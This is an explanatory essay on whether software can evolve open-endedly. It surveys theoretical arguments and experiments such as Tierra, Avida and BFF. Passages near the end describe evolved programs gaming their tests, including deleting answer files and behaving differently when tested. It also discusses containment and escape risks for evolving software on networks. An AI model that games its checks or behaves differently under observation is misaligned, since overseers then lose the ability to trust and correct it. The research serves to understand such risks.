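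A description is useless without something to read it. In a cell, the machinery that translates genes into proteins gives the genes their meaning, and it is itself made of molecules that the genes specify. Mutations can therefore alter the machinery as well as the genes it reads. The environment tests the two together when the organism lives or dies. Pattee calls this arrangement semantic closure, where "closure" refers to a loop between symbols and matter, not to isolation from the world.

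One objection to open-ended evolution in software is that the processor doesn't evolve along with the programs. It determines what each instruction does, but it is built in a factory, and no program running on it can change it. If open-ended evolution requires the processor to evolve too, software is not capable of it.

The processor corresponds to the laws of chemistry, which give an organism's molecules their properties and which no organism builds, so the objection rests on the wrong comparison. Programs can build their own readers on top of the processor, which is what matters here. *Open Questions* describes a version of Stringmol that follows von Neumann's plan, with a genome that encodes the machines acting on it. In another system, EvoMachina, one machine mutates other machines, and another mutates the mutators, including itself.

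Real physics is still richer than simulated physics. A gene lists the amino acids of a protein in order but contains no instructions for folding the chain, because physical forces fold it. In Rocha's terms, the genetic code gains short descriptions but loses generality, since it can specify only what amino acids can make. Von Neumann's simple logical parts required very complicated descriptions and a grid whose cells had 29 possible states. A programmer can imitate biology by letting genes specify parts that then organise themselves by the simulation's rules, and Rocha found that this solved some optimisation problems with shorter descriptions. But because simulated physics is less rich, *Open Questions* doubts that EvoMachina would ever evolve crossover, the swapping of sections between two genomes.

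Rocha goes further and says von Neumann showed that reproduction from such descriptions, plus mutation, leads to open-ended evolution, although von Neumann had left that question open. Semantic closure may be necessary for unlimited evolution, but nobody has shown that it is sufficient.

Adams, Jacopin and colleagues (2024) raise a more recent version of the worry in *An Open-Ended Approach to Understanding Local, Emergent Conservation Laws in Biological Evolution*. A computer can produce new states for ever just by counting, but biology also produces new rules from within. A cell's membrane confines the molecules inside it, and those molecules maintain the membrane. In a typical computer model, however, the programmer or the hardware maintains the constraints. Even in machine learning, where training keeps changing the model, the training method stays the same until researchers replace it.

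They present this as a puzzle for future research and don't claim that it is insoluble. In the game Nomic, players can change the rules, including the rule that tells them to obey the rules. A program can rewrite its own code while it runs, at least in languages such as Python. But according to *Open Questions*, there is still no practical way to model changes to the rules by which a system's structure evolves. This gap in what researchers know how to build doesn't show that a computer is unsuitable for building it.

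### Rosen's proof about organisms and machines

Robert Rosen, a mathematical biologist, claimed in his 1991 book *Life Itself* to have proved that no computer can fully reproduce the organisation of a living thing. Chu and Ho rebuilt the proof step by step in *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life* (2006), because Rosen had left several of its central terms undefined.

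The proof uses Aristotle's notion of an efficient cause, which is whatever makes a thing, as a carpenter makes a table. In the proof, *A* stands for food, *B* for the substances a body makes from it, and *f* for the metabolism that makes them. Metabolism wears out, so the organism also needs a repair process, Φ, that rebuilds *f* out of *B*. Φ must be rebuilt too, and any repairer added for it would need its own repairer, so Rosen let *f* rebuild Φ. Every maker in the system is then also made by the system, and only food comes from outside. Rosen called such a system closed to efficient causation, even though it takes in food, and held that all organisms have this property.

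He then argued by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a machine has this organisation. A complete list of the states of its parts then describes the machine completely.
2. Such a machine is the sum of its parts, and each function belongs to some definite part.
3. Because *f* has two functions, it must consist of two parts, *f*₁, which makes *B*, and *f*₂, which makes Φ.
4. Something must rebuild *f*₁ and *f*₂ separately, so Φ must also split in two.
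5. Now *f*₂ has two repairers to make and must split again, and so on. At every stage some part has nothing to rebuild it.
6. The loop never closes, so no machine has the organisation of a living thing.

Chu and Ho reject the claim that every function in a machine belongs to a definite part. They imagine a machine built in one region of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state by fixed rules, next to an identical region where every cell is idle. Suppose a cell in the working region carries out some function. If we instead set up the machine in the other region and leave the first one idle, that cell is still there, with the same place in the description, but it no longer carries out any function. So what a part does depends on the rest of the system, even in something that is clearly a machine.

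If machines do not confine functions to parts, Rosen's argument for splitting *f* fails. If he insists that they must, ordinary computers are not machines, and his proof no longer separates computers from organisms. Chu and Ho conclude that the proof is wrong, but leave open whether life in software is possible.

The same is true of everyday programs. A routine that copies blocks of memory may copy a user's file at one moment and the program that contains the routine at the next, using the same code for both.

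There is also a reply from mathematics. One way of writing Rosen's organisation is as three equations:

*B* = *f*(*A*), *f* = Φ(*B*), Φ = *B*(*f*).

In this version, *B* rebuilds Φ. The equations are circular, since the same item is a product in one line and a maker in another, but *Open Questions* cites a solution in the lambda calculus, a notation in which functions can take functions as inputs, even themselves. This notation can express exactly what a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute, so the solution refutes the claim that circular production is beyond computation. It does not produce a living program, however. Some calculations in the notation never finish, and *Open Questions* concedes that a large gap separates such equations from any plausible biological mechanism.

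López-Díaz, Sayama and Gershenson defend Rosen in *The Origin and Evolution of Information Handling* (2024). They think that many critics have misunderstood him, and that his real point was that step-by-step computation cannot capture self-reference. They adopt Jannie Hofmeyr's revised model, which allows heritable variation and drops some of Rosen's mathematical restrictions. Following an earlier proposal, they argue that a single automaton cannot model an organism but that a group of automata exchanging information might.

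One ordinary computer can imitate any fixed, finite group of ordinary computers by working through them in turn and passing along their messages. If the group can model an organism, so can the single machine, unless the communication itself does something no computer can. López-Díaz and colleagues do call the processes of life "hypercomputational", meaning that they go beyond what a Turing machine can do, but that claim would need its own argument. Even if they are right about single machines, they leave room for groups of machines that communicate, such as the internet.

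### Uses that nobody can list

Roli and Kauffman (2020) argue in *Emergence of Organisms* that nothing truly new can emerge in a simulator. They say a screwdriver has an indefinite number of uses, because no procedure could list them all or generate the next one. The uses depend on what else is around and what the user wants. An engine block can serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight, or something to crack a coconut on, and nobody could deduce the last of these from the first. Evolution works by stumbling on such uses. A simulator, however, has to represent each object by a definite set of properties and relations, and in principle someone could list every use those allow.

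They illustrate the alternative with floor-sweeping robots. Suppose the floor has bumps near the sockets where the robots recharge. One robot hits an obstacle and gets a dent that happens to fit the bumps, which lets it find the sockets faster. The dent has become a bump detector, although nobody designed one. Another robot damages a wheel in a way that happens to fit the first robot's dent, so it can follow that robot to a socket. If dents were heritable, selection could spread and refine them.

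Roli and Kauffman think a physical body is not enough if engineers still decide what matters. A designer who gives a sweeping robot a camera and a battery gauge but no thermometer decides in advance what it can discover. They want robots that can develop their own sensors and effectors, and they expect evolving hardware to make artificial organisms possible. They object to simulations and conventional robot design, but not to artificial evolution.

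Their premise about screwdrivers is convincing, but they wrongly infer from it that a fixed set of states cannot hold new uses. The alphabet fixes the set of all possible 2,000-character pages. That set contains every poem of that length that anyone will ever write, but there is no procedure for picking out the ones worth reading. Similarly, a computer's designer can specify every state its memory might be in without knowing which will turn out to be a parasite, a defence against parasites or anything else of use to an evolving program. A program's uses depend on the other programs around it, much as a screwdriver's uses depend on the objects around it.

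It is also unclear whether a list of uses "in principle" matters much. Turing proved that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop on a computer with unlimited memory. If the memory is limited, one can find out by running the program until it either stops or returns to an earlier state. The next argument is about how long that might take.

Roli and Kauffman also exclude behaviour that exploits bugs in a simulator, such as an error that lets a robot gain energy by moving backwards. This is reasonable for their purposes, because a bug reflects the designer's ignorance rather than a new possibility in the world. But anyone trying to keep control of software has to worry about unlisted uses, and exploiting a bug is one of them. Their argument survives only as a claim about prediction, and that claim makes evolving systems look less controllable.

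### A finite machine must repeat itself

The simplest of the five arguments is mathematically sound. In a deterministic machine, the present state fixes the next one. Suppose such a machine has *N* possible states and receives no outside input. After *N* steps it has been in *N* + 1 states, counting the first, so it must have been in at least one of them twice. From then on it repeats the same sequence of states for ever, and nothing new can happen. Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation*, call the longest possible time before a repeat the Poincaré recurrence time. For a row of *w* cells that each hold a 0 or a 1, it is 2ʷ steps.

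The bound is very large even for tiny machines. One kilobyte of memory contains 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 bits, so it has

2⁸¹⁹² ≈ 10²⁴⁶⁶

possible states. The universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. A machine that had passed through 10¹⁸ states every second since the beginning would have visited about 4 × 10³⁵ of them, or one in every 10²⁴³⁰. Fifteen bytes of memory would have been enough to keep it from running out.

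A machine may repeat itself well before it has gone through every possible state. If its rule sent each state to another chosen at random, the first repetition would typically come after roughly the square root of the number of states. For one kilobyte of memory that is about 10¹²³³ steps, still more than any computer could run. Many actual programs fall into a loop almost at once, but they do so because of how the particular program works, not because of the size of the memory.

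A machine with plenty of unused states won't necessarily keep evolving, either. A program that only counts can pass through every state of its memory before it repeats, yet nobody would call it open-ended. At realistic scales, therefore, the limit on the number of states doesn't determine whether evolution is open-ended. In experiments where evolving programs reach a plateau, the programs stop producing new things long before they run short of states, so the plateau needs another explanation.

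Another problem with the argument is that it would also apply to biological evolution if the part of the universe that affects life on Earth is finite and deterministic. *The Effects of Interaction Functions Between Two Cellular Automata* (2020) makes the related point that life as a whole appears to evolve open-endedly, although the larger system around it need not be open-ended.

Part of a larger system can go longer without repeating than it could alone. Three cells that follow a fixed rule in isolation must repeat within 8 steps. If they are connected to ten others that can alter their rule, the whole system has 2¹³ = 8,192 states, and the three cells may run for thousands of steps without settling into a cycle. Adams and colleagues base their definition of open-ended evolution on this. They divide a system into an "organism" and an "environment" and require the organism to run longer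 before repeating than it could by itself. They also require it to follow some path that no fixed rule could have produced, which excludes mere counting. They tested cellular automata whose rules changed over time in three ways. Rules that depended on the organism's own state did best, and were the only ones that kept producing such behaviour as the system grew.

### From "not open-ended" to "not dangerous"

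Two limits on software still look serious after these replies. A program sealed inside a simulation does not gain the ability to sense anything its designer left out, and researchers do not yet know how to make software keep renewing its own rules from within. Either limit would be reassuring only if the software people use were sealed, or if sealed software could do no harm.

Much of the software in use is open to the outside world. A program on a network receives data that its author never saw and runs updates written after its release. It may also buy things, or send instructions to people and devices. If a program pays someone to connect a thermometer to its computer, it has gained a new sensor in Cariani's sense, though the processor's instruction set stays the same. If it ordered new processors to run on, it would be helping to build the machinery that runs it, as genes help to build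 the machinery that reads them. Being a program does not rule out any of this, though how much of it present systems can do without human help is a separate question.

A connection to the world does not by itself make a program creative. Adams and colleagues warn that a simple system with an open boundary can appear to generate endless novelty when all the novelty comes from outside. A program that passes on people's inventions is like this, and it would also depend on those people, who could disconnect it. For evolution to continue without human direction, the program would have to use what it receives in ways that help it survive and spread.

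Sealed software can do harm through recombination alone. Every computer virus so far, including Michelangelo, has been a combination of instructions that some processor could already run.

A fixed alphabet of instructions does not give defenders a list of threats either. Suppose a processor has only 32 instructions. There are 32²⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible programs that are 20 instructions long. A scanner that had recorded a billion of them a second since the beginning of the universe would have covered about one in 3,000. Nearly all of these programs would do nothing useful, but defenders would still have to find the ones that did.

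An evolving population can therefore produce something its owners cannot handle and then never produce anything new again. After it reaches this plateau, it can still do damage with the abilities it already has. A population that has stopped changing is easier to study, but this helps defenders only if they can still find and remove it.

The arguments about closure are a reason to test evolving software in isolation. If Cariani is right, a program with no outside connections will not develop new ones by rearranging its own instructions. But somebody has to check that the isolation is real. Layzell did not give his circuits an aerial or a signal to receive, but they came to use the equipment around them for both.

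## What happened when researchers let programs evolve?

The first known experiments in simulated evolution date from 1953 to 1956. Taylor and colleagues report that Nils Aall Barricelli ran them at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, as a member of von Neumann's group. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026) describe his rules in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* and have repeated some of the work.

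Barricelli's world was a row of 512 cells, each empty or holding a whole number. In each generation a number moves by its own value, so a 3 in cell 10 goes to cell 13. The 3 also makes a copy of itself if cell 13 held another number in the previous generation. If that number was a 5, the copy goes in cell 15, five cells from where the 3 started. When two numbers land in the same cell, another rule, which Barricelli varied, either combines them into a new number or destroys both.

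Groups of numbers that reproduced together soon appeared. Some repaired themselves after damage, some exchanged sections with other groups, and some were parasites that could multiply only beside a host. When Barricelli applied a single collision rule to the whole row, groups formed but their evolution was not open-ended. It lasted longer when different patches of the row had different rules. He also made groups that competed for the same space play a simple game, with their numbers encoding a strategy. The winner reproduced, and the strategies improved.

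### Tierra

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the biologist Thomas Ray tried to imitate the Cambrian explosion, when dozens of major animal groups appeared in a geologically short time. Ray, who had worked for years in tropical forests, wrote one self-copying program by hand and built a digital world, Tierra, for its descendants.

Tierra is software that simulates a computer nobody has built. Its memory, which Ray called the soup, holds 60,000 instructions. Each program in the soup has its own simulated processor, and the programs take turns running. Almost any random change breaks ordinary machine code, so Ray designed a language with only 32 instructions that breaks less easily. To jump to another part of the code, a program specifies a short pattern of zeros and ones instead of a numbered address, and the system looks for the nearest stretch of code that matches it.

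A run proceeds as follows:

1. Ray places a single program of 80 instructions, the ancestor, in the soup. It locates the markers at its own beginning and end and subtracts one position from the other to get its length.
2. It reserves a free block of memory of that length and copies itself there one instruction at a time.
3. It then divides. The copy gets a processor of its own, and the parent starts on the next copy. The first copy takes 839 steps and each later one 813.
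4. Meanwhile the system introduces errors. It flips a random bit in the soup about once for every 10,000 instructions that the programs execute, and it miscopies about one instruction in every 1,000 to 2,500. For a program of 80 instructions, that means a copying error in about one copy out of every 12 to 31. Instructions also occasionally give a slightly wrong result.
5. Once the soup is about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper deletes whichever program is at the front of a queue. New programs join at the back, and a program moves forward when it executes an instruction that fails, so defective programs tend to die early.

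The ancestor fills the soup with about 375 copies of itself after roughly 400,000 instructions have run. From then on, the programs compete for memory and running time without anyone scoring them.

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. One kind began with a single flipped bit. The ancestor marks the start of its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110. If a mutation turns the first pattern into the second, the program measures its length only up to the start of the copying routine, and so copies only 45 instructions. The offspring has no copying routine, but when it calls for one, the system searches the surrounding memory. If an ancestor is near enough, the offspring runs the ancestor's routine to copy itself. This was possible because Ray had stopped programs from overwriting each other's code but not from reading or running it.

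When hosts are scarce, most parasites find no copying routine within range. Their failed calls move them up the reaper's queue, and they die off until the hosts recover. Ray saw the same cycles that ecologists see in predators and prey. Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the 45-instruction parasite, and a parasite of 51 instructions later got past that resistance.

Then hyperparasites appeared. When a parasite runs a hyperparasite's copying routine, the routine keeps control and loads the hyperparasite's location and length into the parasite's processor, which from then on copies the hyperparasite. In Ray's runs this drove the parasites to extinction. The remaining populations consisted of close relatives, and programs of 61 instructions evolved among them that could reproduce only next to others like themselves. Eventually cheats of 27 instructions appeared between these neighbours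 and took control as it passed from one to the next.

None of this was in the ancestor, which Ray had written to debug the simulator. He also found that evolution in the soup could continue without the errors he had built in, because parasites make inexact copies and move pieces of code between programs, which produces new variants. To stop evolution while he studied the ecology, he set the mutation rate to zero and, if parasites were present, also had to require every program to produce exact copies of itself.

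The longest runs lasted up to 2.86 billion instructions. In runs that favoured neither large nor small programs, program lengths stayed near 80 for at least 178 million instructions. They then jumped to between 400 and 800 within one or two million instructions. Ray had not seen these populations move to a substantially different size range after that. Two populations died out, probably because their programs had grown so long that almost every copy contained errors.

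Ray called the evolution in Tierra open-ended in 1991, but his later judgement was more sober. In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, Ray (1995) wrote that a main obstacle was that a simple program of twenty to sixty bytes copies itself too quickly for any complicated program to beat it. When programs are selected only for how well they copy themselves, they gain nothing from learning to do anything else.

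### Avida and the reward for computation

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown began developing Avida in the early 1990s. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) explains that Avida also starts with a hand-written ancestor whose descendants copy their own code into new memory and split off. In Avida, though, a program that performs certain extra computations gets more running time, so it can leave more copies even if its code is longer.

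*The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (Lenski, Ofria, Pennock and Adami, 2003) describes the best-known Avida experiment. The researchers gave programs numbers as input and rewarded them for performing nine logical operations, with larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest, "equals", compares two numbers bit by bit and reports where they agree. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When the researchers rewarded only "equals", it evolved in none of 50. The complex ability came from pieces that had already been useful for something else.

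Selection in this Avida experiment is partly artificial. A program still has to copy itself, but the researchers decide which computations earn extra processor time. These rewards lead programs to evolve abilities well beyond fast copying, but only toward the operations on the researchers' list. Once a population can perform all nine, a tenth operation earns it no extra time.

### Self-copying programs from random code

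Tierra and Avida both start with a program that someone wrote. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, most of them at Google, asked whether self-copying programs would appear without one. They filled a soup with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. The programs' language, BFF, extends Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language, and only ten of the 256 possible byte values are BFF instructions. The computer repeatedly picks two programs at random, joins them end to end, runs the result and cuts it in half again. While running, the code can overwrite any part of the joined string. The computer doesn't test programs or reward them for anything they do.

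The researchers detected takeovers by compressing the contents of the soup, because many copies of one program compress far better than random bytes. In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds. Removing random mutation made little difference. When the researchers inserted a self-copying program by hand, it took over within 128 rounds in only 22 per cent of runs, because a partner's code can destroy it before it spreads.

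Whether self-copying programs took over depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, they took over nearly every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, no takeover occurred even after billions of executions, although a self-copying program spread readily if someone supplied it. The shortest one the researchers managed to write in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long. A variant of the language allows a 25-byte one, but that did not appear by chance either.

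The 2024 paper attributed the self-copying programs mainly to programs modifying themselves and each other, and only to a lesser extent to random mutation. Members of the same team have since revised this. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that examines individual programs, so they no longer had to wait for a takeover. It runs a program against random partners several times over and checks whether working copies survive. They then counted how many programs they had to test before the first success:

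| Source of the programs | Programs tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Programs interacting in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one especially useful byte value made more common | 94,000 |

Interaction did better than blind sampling but much worse than sampling from a well-chosen mixture. Gradual mutation with the best mixture also beat the soup, even when it changed only one byte in 200 at each step. The next stage does require interaction, because a self-copying program cannot spread without it. When Knierim and colleagues restricted how copied fragments could combine into longer ones, self-copying programs still appeared but did not take over.

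Self-replication can therefore arise with little computation where a short self-copying program exists and the language tolerates random code. These experiments provide much less evidence about what happens after replicators appear. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw later generations compete and change, but in one set-up, a single long tape of Forth code, the programs stayed broadly similar after they took over.

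### Measuring novelty

In *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Taylor (2015) knew of no artificial-life system that had escaped the usual plateau and stayed interesting enough that its owner was unwilling to switch it off. This test is informal, and a researcher who lost interest might miss something.

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard devised a more objective one, known as evolutionary activity statistics. It starts by choosing the components to track, such as the distinct genotypes in a digital population or the families in the fossil record. Each component *i* has a counter, *a*ᵢ, which rises by one for every unit of time in which the component is present. If a component persists in spite of competition, it is presumably good for something. With *D* as the number of components present at a given time, the two main measures are

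mean activity = (sum of all *a*ᵢ) / *D*

new activity = (sum of those *a*ᵢ that have only just passed a threshold) / *D*.

The threshold is meant to exclude components that have lasted by luck. Researchers set it by running a "shadow" copy of the system, where births, deaths and mutations happen at the same rates but chance alone decides which programs reproduce and which die.

Suppose five genotypes have counters of 2, 3, 40, 50 and 105. Mean activity is 200/5 = 40. If counters in the shadow rarely exceed 35, and "just passed" means between 35 and 45, only the third genotype counts as a new success, and new activity is 40/5 = 8. If the same few genotypes then persist forever, mean activity keeps rising but new activity drops to zero. Evolution counts as unbounded if new activity stays above zero while either diversity or mean activity keeps growing.

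In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (1998), Bedau, Snyder and Packard applied these measures to the fossil record and to Echo, a model ecosystem by the computer scientist John Holland. They found unbounded growth in adaptive activity in the fossil record but not in Echo. However, younger rocks are better sampled than older ones, which exaggerates the growth in diversity in the fossil record.

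Some later systems, including Channon's Geb, have passed the test. But Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016) point out in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty* that these systems remain far from the diversity and complexity of nature, which casts doubt on the test. Its statistics measure whether new components keep succeeding, but don't distinguish a major innovation, such as an eye, from a minor variant of something old. It is well established that Tierra-like systems plateau, but whether a handful of others do depends on the definition used.

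### Why the novelty runs out

Taylor concludes from sixty years of such experiments that variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction are not enough for open-ended evolution. He proposes five requirements:

1. Individuals must reproduce robustly. Tierra and Avida ensure this by forbidding programs to overwrite each other, which makes prolonged evolution possible but also limits how they can interact.
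2. The medium must allow a practically unlimited variety of individuals and interactions. Most systems let organisms evolve new ways of processing information, but not new ways of sensing and acting.
3. Individuals must be able to produce offspring more complex than themselves, either alone, as in von Neumann's design, or by combining with others.
4. Small changes must often lead to variants that are at least about as fit as their parents. Otherwise evolution gets stuck.
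5. Something must keep driving change. In nature this is largely other organisms, which evolve too and so keep altering the conditions of success.

The second and fifth requirements fit the experiments well. Barricelli prolonged evolution by varying the rules from place to place, and programs in Avida evolved complex abilities when researchers added rewards for them. Tierra's most inventive period was the contest between hosts and parasites, in which each change on one side altered what succeeded on the other. Taylor also claims that the five requirements together are sufficient, but he cites no system that meets them all, so this claim is a conjecture.

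Recent work has made more progress on how replication starts than on how to sustain novelty. The claim for Stringmol discussed earlier depends on Banzhaf's definition. Ashford and colleagues have extended Barricelli's world to two dimensions, and ask whether open-endedness requires separate organisms to merge into new ones. Knierim and colleagues believe that biology gains much from recombining genes between organisms, but they don't consider the joining of programs in BFF a good model of this recombination, and they call finding a good model an open problem. Another approach changes the source of variation by having language models write the variants.

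### Programs that exploit their tests

A system can be far from open-ended and still surprise its owner. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected first-hand accounts from researchers whose evolving programs had done something they did not expect. Many involve a flaw in the test or the simulator:

- A system for repairing faulty software had to mend a sorting program. The tests checked whether the output was in order, and the evolved version returned an empty list, which has nothing out of order.
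- Another program deleted the file of correct answers with which the test compared its output. The test then gave it a perfect score.
- Controllers for braking an aircraft as it landed applied a force so large that the simulator could not store the number and recorded it as zero, which looked like a perfectly gentle landing.

In an experiment with Avida, Ofria wanted to study the effects of mutation without letting programs evolve to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he tested the mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while and then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers. These programs passed the test and then copied themselves rapidly in the main population.

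Ofria changed the test so that its inputs matched those in the main population. Copying speeds still rose, because some programs now performed the rewarded computations only part of the time. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of looking slow in a single test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed in the main population and removing any program that outpaced its ancestors.

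Ofria's filter removed fast programs that looked fast when tested, so the fast programs left to reproduce were those that looked slow. None of the programs understood that they were being tested. Virus scanners face the same problem outside the laboratory. Even with complete control over the programs, including the ability to pause the system and inspect or delete any of them, Ofria needed three attempts to enforce one simple rule.

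We can't estimate from the collection how often this happens, because people contribute anecdotes that are surprising. None of these programs escaped. The one that deleted the answers used file access that its test had left open, and Ofria's programs stayed inside Avida throughout. Containment limited where the programs could act, but they still behaved in unintended ways within those limits.

### Containment and Ray's reserve

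Before he built Tierra, Ray considered the risk that evolving programs might escape. He warned that self-copying programs evolving in the machine code of real computers might become viruses or worms (programs that spread between computers without a user's help), and that their changing code could make them hard to eradicate. This was his most urgent reason for using an imaginary computer, whose instructions no physical processor runs directly. Outside Tierra, a Tierran program is only data, and Ray compared its danger to that of a text file.

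In 1995 Ray proposed extending this arrangement across the internet. Volunteers would run Tierra in the background on thousands of machines, and programs could move between them. Tierra would use only idle processor time, which would be more plentiful at night, so programs might benefit from migrating around the planet to stay in the dark. Ray hoped that a large and changing environment would finally favor complex programs and set off a digital Cambrian explosion. People would then search this reserve for useful programs, as their ancestors had searched for wild plants and animals to domesticate. Before delivering such a program to customers, developers would remove its ability to reproduce and keep it where it could not mutate.

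Ray argued that the reserve would be safe for these reasons:

1. The programs run only on Tierra's imaginary computer.
2. They never use the real network directly. When a program tries to send something, the simulator carries the message to another copy of Tierra.
3. The simulator itself neither copies itself nor evolves.
4. What travels over the network is therefore harmless data, like an e-mail. The people who write e-mails are also beyond anyone's control, and some are malicious, but the mail program only passes on their words.

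The *Network Tierra FAQ* adds that if a program specifies a network address, Tierra replaces it with the closest address of a participating machine. Ray also planned strict limits on traffic so that a mutant could not flood the network.

The argument is sound if the simulator has no exploitable flaws, but e-mail software has had such flaws. In 1988 the Morris worm spread across the internet partly by sending commands to a faulty mail program, which carried them out. Data is harmless only while the software that reads it treats it as data. Tierra's programs would also have produced vast numbers of unusual messages, and unusual input is a good way to find faults in software.

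Even so, accidental escape was improbable. The exploits in Lehman's collection spread because each brought an immediate reward inside the system. A Tierran program that broke through to the real machine would also have to happen to carry code that could run on the real processor and copy itself there. A partial escape route would give no advantage, so selection would not build one step by step. Evolution would be far more likely to produce a program that exploited a flaw to get extra running time inside Tierra.

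Sun Microsystems hired Tsutomu Shimomura, a security expert, to review the project. At a workshop on it, nobody considered escape realistic, and the discussion turned to how people might misuse the reserve. Shimomura suggested that an outsider might release a program that secretly used the reserve's thousands of donated computers for work such as breaking codes. Ray thought natural selection would remove this extra burden, but he conceded that someone could keep such programs going by flooding the reserve with them from fake machines. According to *A network experiment*, Ray had assembled a trial network of borrowed computers so that Shimomura could test its security, but Shimomura chose not to during the workshop.

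The reserve would also have been harder to shut down than Tierra on one machine. Each volunteer could stop the simulator at any time, causing a local catastrophe for the programs, but ending the whole experiment would have required every volunteer to stop. Ray wanted long-term commitments from the volunteers, and if complexity began to evolve, he wanted the reserve to become a permanent part of the network.

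## Why has ordinary software not evolved by itself, and have language models changed that?

Ray protected his programs from most of the hazards of real computing by running them inside a simulator, in a language he had designed to survive mutation. Computer viruses and worms have had no such protection. They have copied themselves between real computers for more than forty years, while antivirus software has destroyed them in huge numbers. If ordinary software can evolve without human direction, we should expect to see it first in viruses and worms.

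### Viruses compared with living things

In *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (1994), Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, checked computer viruses against a list of properties associated with life and found some close matches. A virus contains a description of itself, interacts with its surroundings and usually stops working if someone removes part of it. The number of infected systems was roughly doubling every year. One virus, DenZuk, searched for copies of the Brain virus and overwrote them, as a predator might.

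Spafford was less impressed by the way computer viruses reproduce. The computer does the copying and supplies the energy, and it would use just as much energy running a game. He compared a virus to the blueprints for a photocopier, which do nothing until someone follows them. This objection is weak because biological viruses also rely on their hosts' machinery to copy them.

Spafford's objection about evolution is much stronger. Some viruses existed in more than a dozen versions, which could differ by two or three instructions or in the whole way they spread. But Spafford attributed these differences to programmers, who altered viruses to get past antivirus software or to cause a different kind of damage. The DenZuk virus attacked the Brain virus because someone had written it to. Two strains of a Macintosh virus did combine without human help, but their offspring usually could not reproduce.

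Spafford thought someone could conceivably write a virus that evolved. He expected it to be far larger than most of the programs it infected, and probably larger than the operating system, so it might not run on enough machines to evolve. He gave no calculation for this. The ancestor program in Tierra needed only 80 instructions, though it was written in a language made for the purpose.

In *Darwin Inside the Machines*, Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011) put the number of new malicious programs in 2007 at over 700,000. As far as they knew, people were still writing all of them. Péter Ször worked for the antivirus company Symantec, and Christoph Adami helped create Avida.

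*Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession* (Smith, 2014) compares 25 years of malware (harmful software) to the way grasses on cleared land give way to shrubs and then trees. Changes in the computing environment, competition between malicious programs and the response of antivirus software all favoured new types of malware over old ones. The comparison is good, but succession can happen without evolution. The trees on cleared land grow from seeds that blew in from elsewhere, and new types of malware also came from outside, because programmers wrote them.

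### Changing appearance and changing function

A polymorphic virus encrypts or rearranges its code differently each time it copies itself, so a scanner cannot rely on finding a fixed pattern of bytes. Spafford did not count this as evolution, because the structure changes at random while the function stays the same. Iliopoulos and his colleagues call this kind of change "cryptic variation". If defenders learn to recognise what the virus does, they can detect every copy equally well, however different the copies look.

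Polymorphic viruses also don't pass on the variations that help them survive. If one copy escapes a scanner because of how it happens to be encrypted, its offspring get new encryption, so they are no more likely to escape than the offspring of other copies. Similarly, if moths' colour had nothing to do with their parents' colour, birds could eat the conspicuous ones for ever without making the next generation any harder to see. The viruses do inherit the ability to vary, but a programmer wrote it.

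A few accidents come closer to real evolution. Iliopoulos and colleagues describe a case in which random corruption altered code that the CIH virus did not need for copying itself. The altered version still spread, and most scanners missed it. In another case, an error in Microsoft Word randomly damaged viruses that travelled inside documents, producing thousands of variants. Many still worked because the original viruses contained instructions to carry on after an error.

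The CIH accident satisfies all of Lewontin's conditions. The change was random, the virus passed it on, and the scanners gave the changed virus an advantage. Spafford's claim that programmers are the only source of change is therefore slightly too strong for later viruses. But the corruption only changed how the virus appeared to scanners, and Iliopoulos and colleagues wrote in 2011 that self-evolving malware had yet to appear. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has cited society's success in containing viruses as a reassuring precedent, but the defenders were mostly facing programmers, so their success is weak evidence of how they would do against software that evolved.

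### Copying that is too exact

Lack of time does not explain why computer viruses have not evolved. In a laboratory experiment, one strain of the bacterium *E. coli* gained the ability to feed on citrate after about 31,500 generations. Iliopoulos and colleagues estimate that a computer virus could go through that many generations in a few weeks.

Computer viruses mostly lacked variation. Computers copy data almost perfectly, and they detect and correct many of the errors that do occur. Spafford put the typical length of a virus at 200 to 4,000 bytes. If a computer miscopied one bit in every 10¹⁴, only about one in three billion copies of a 4,000-byte (32,000-bit) virus would contain an error. Ray built a far higher error rate into Tierra.

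A programmer can easily add errors to a program's copies, but the copies must still run. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (Schmidgall, 2021) demonstrates this on a small scale with a program that trains a neural network to output the program's own text, then runs that text as a new program. The first version made exact copies, so it could not evolve. In the second version, each program produced two offspring and slightly changed a few numbers in each, such as the network's size and learning speed.

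At most sixteen programs could run at once, and when a new one appeared, the system shut down the oldest. Nobody scored the programs, but those that trained faster had more chance to reproduce before they were shut down. The average time a program needed to copy itself fell from 175 seconds to 41 over 500 programs. This was natural selection, but Schmidgall acknowledged that the programs' basic behaviour stayed the same, because only a handful of settings could change. A program still runs if its network is made slightly larger, but it may not if its text is changed at random.

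### Does software break before it bends?

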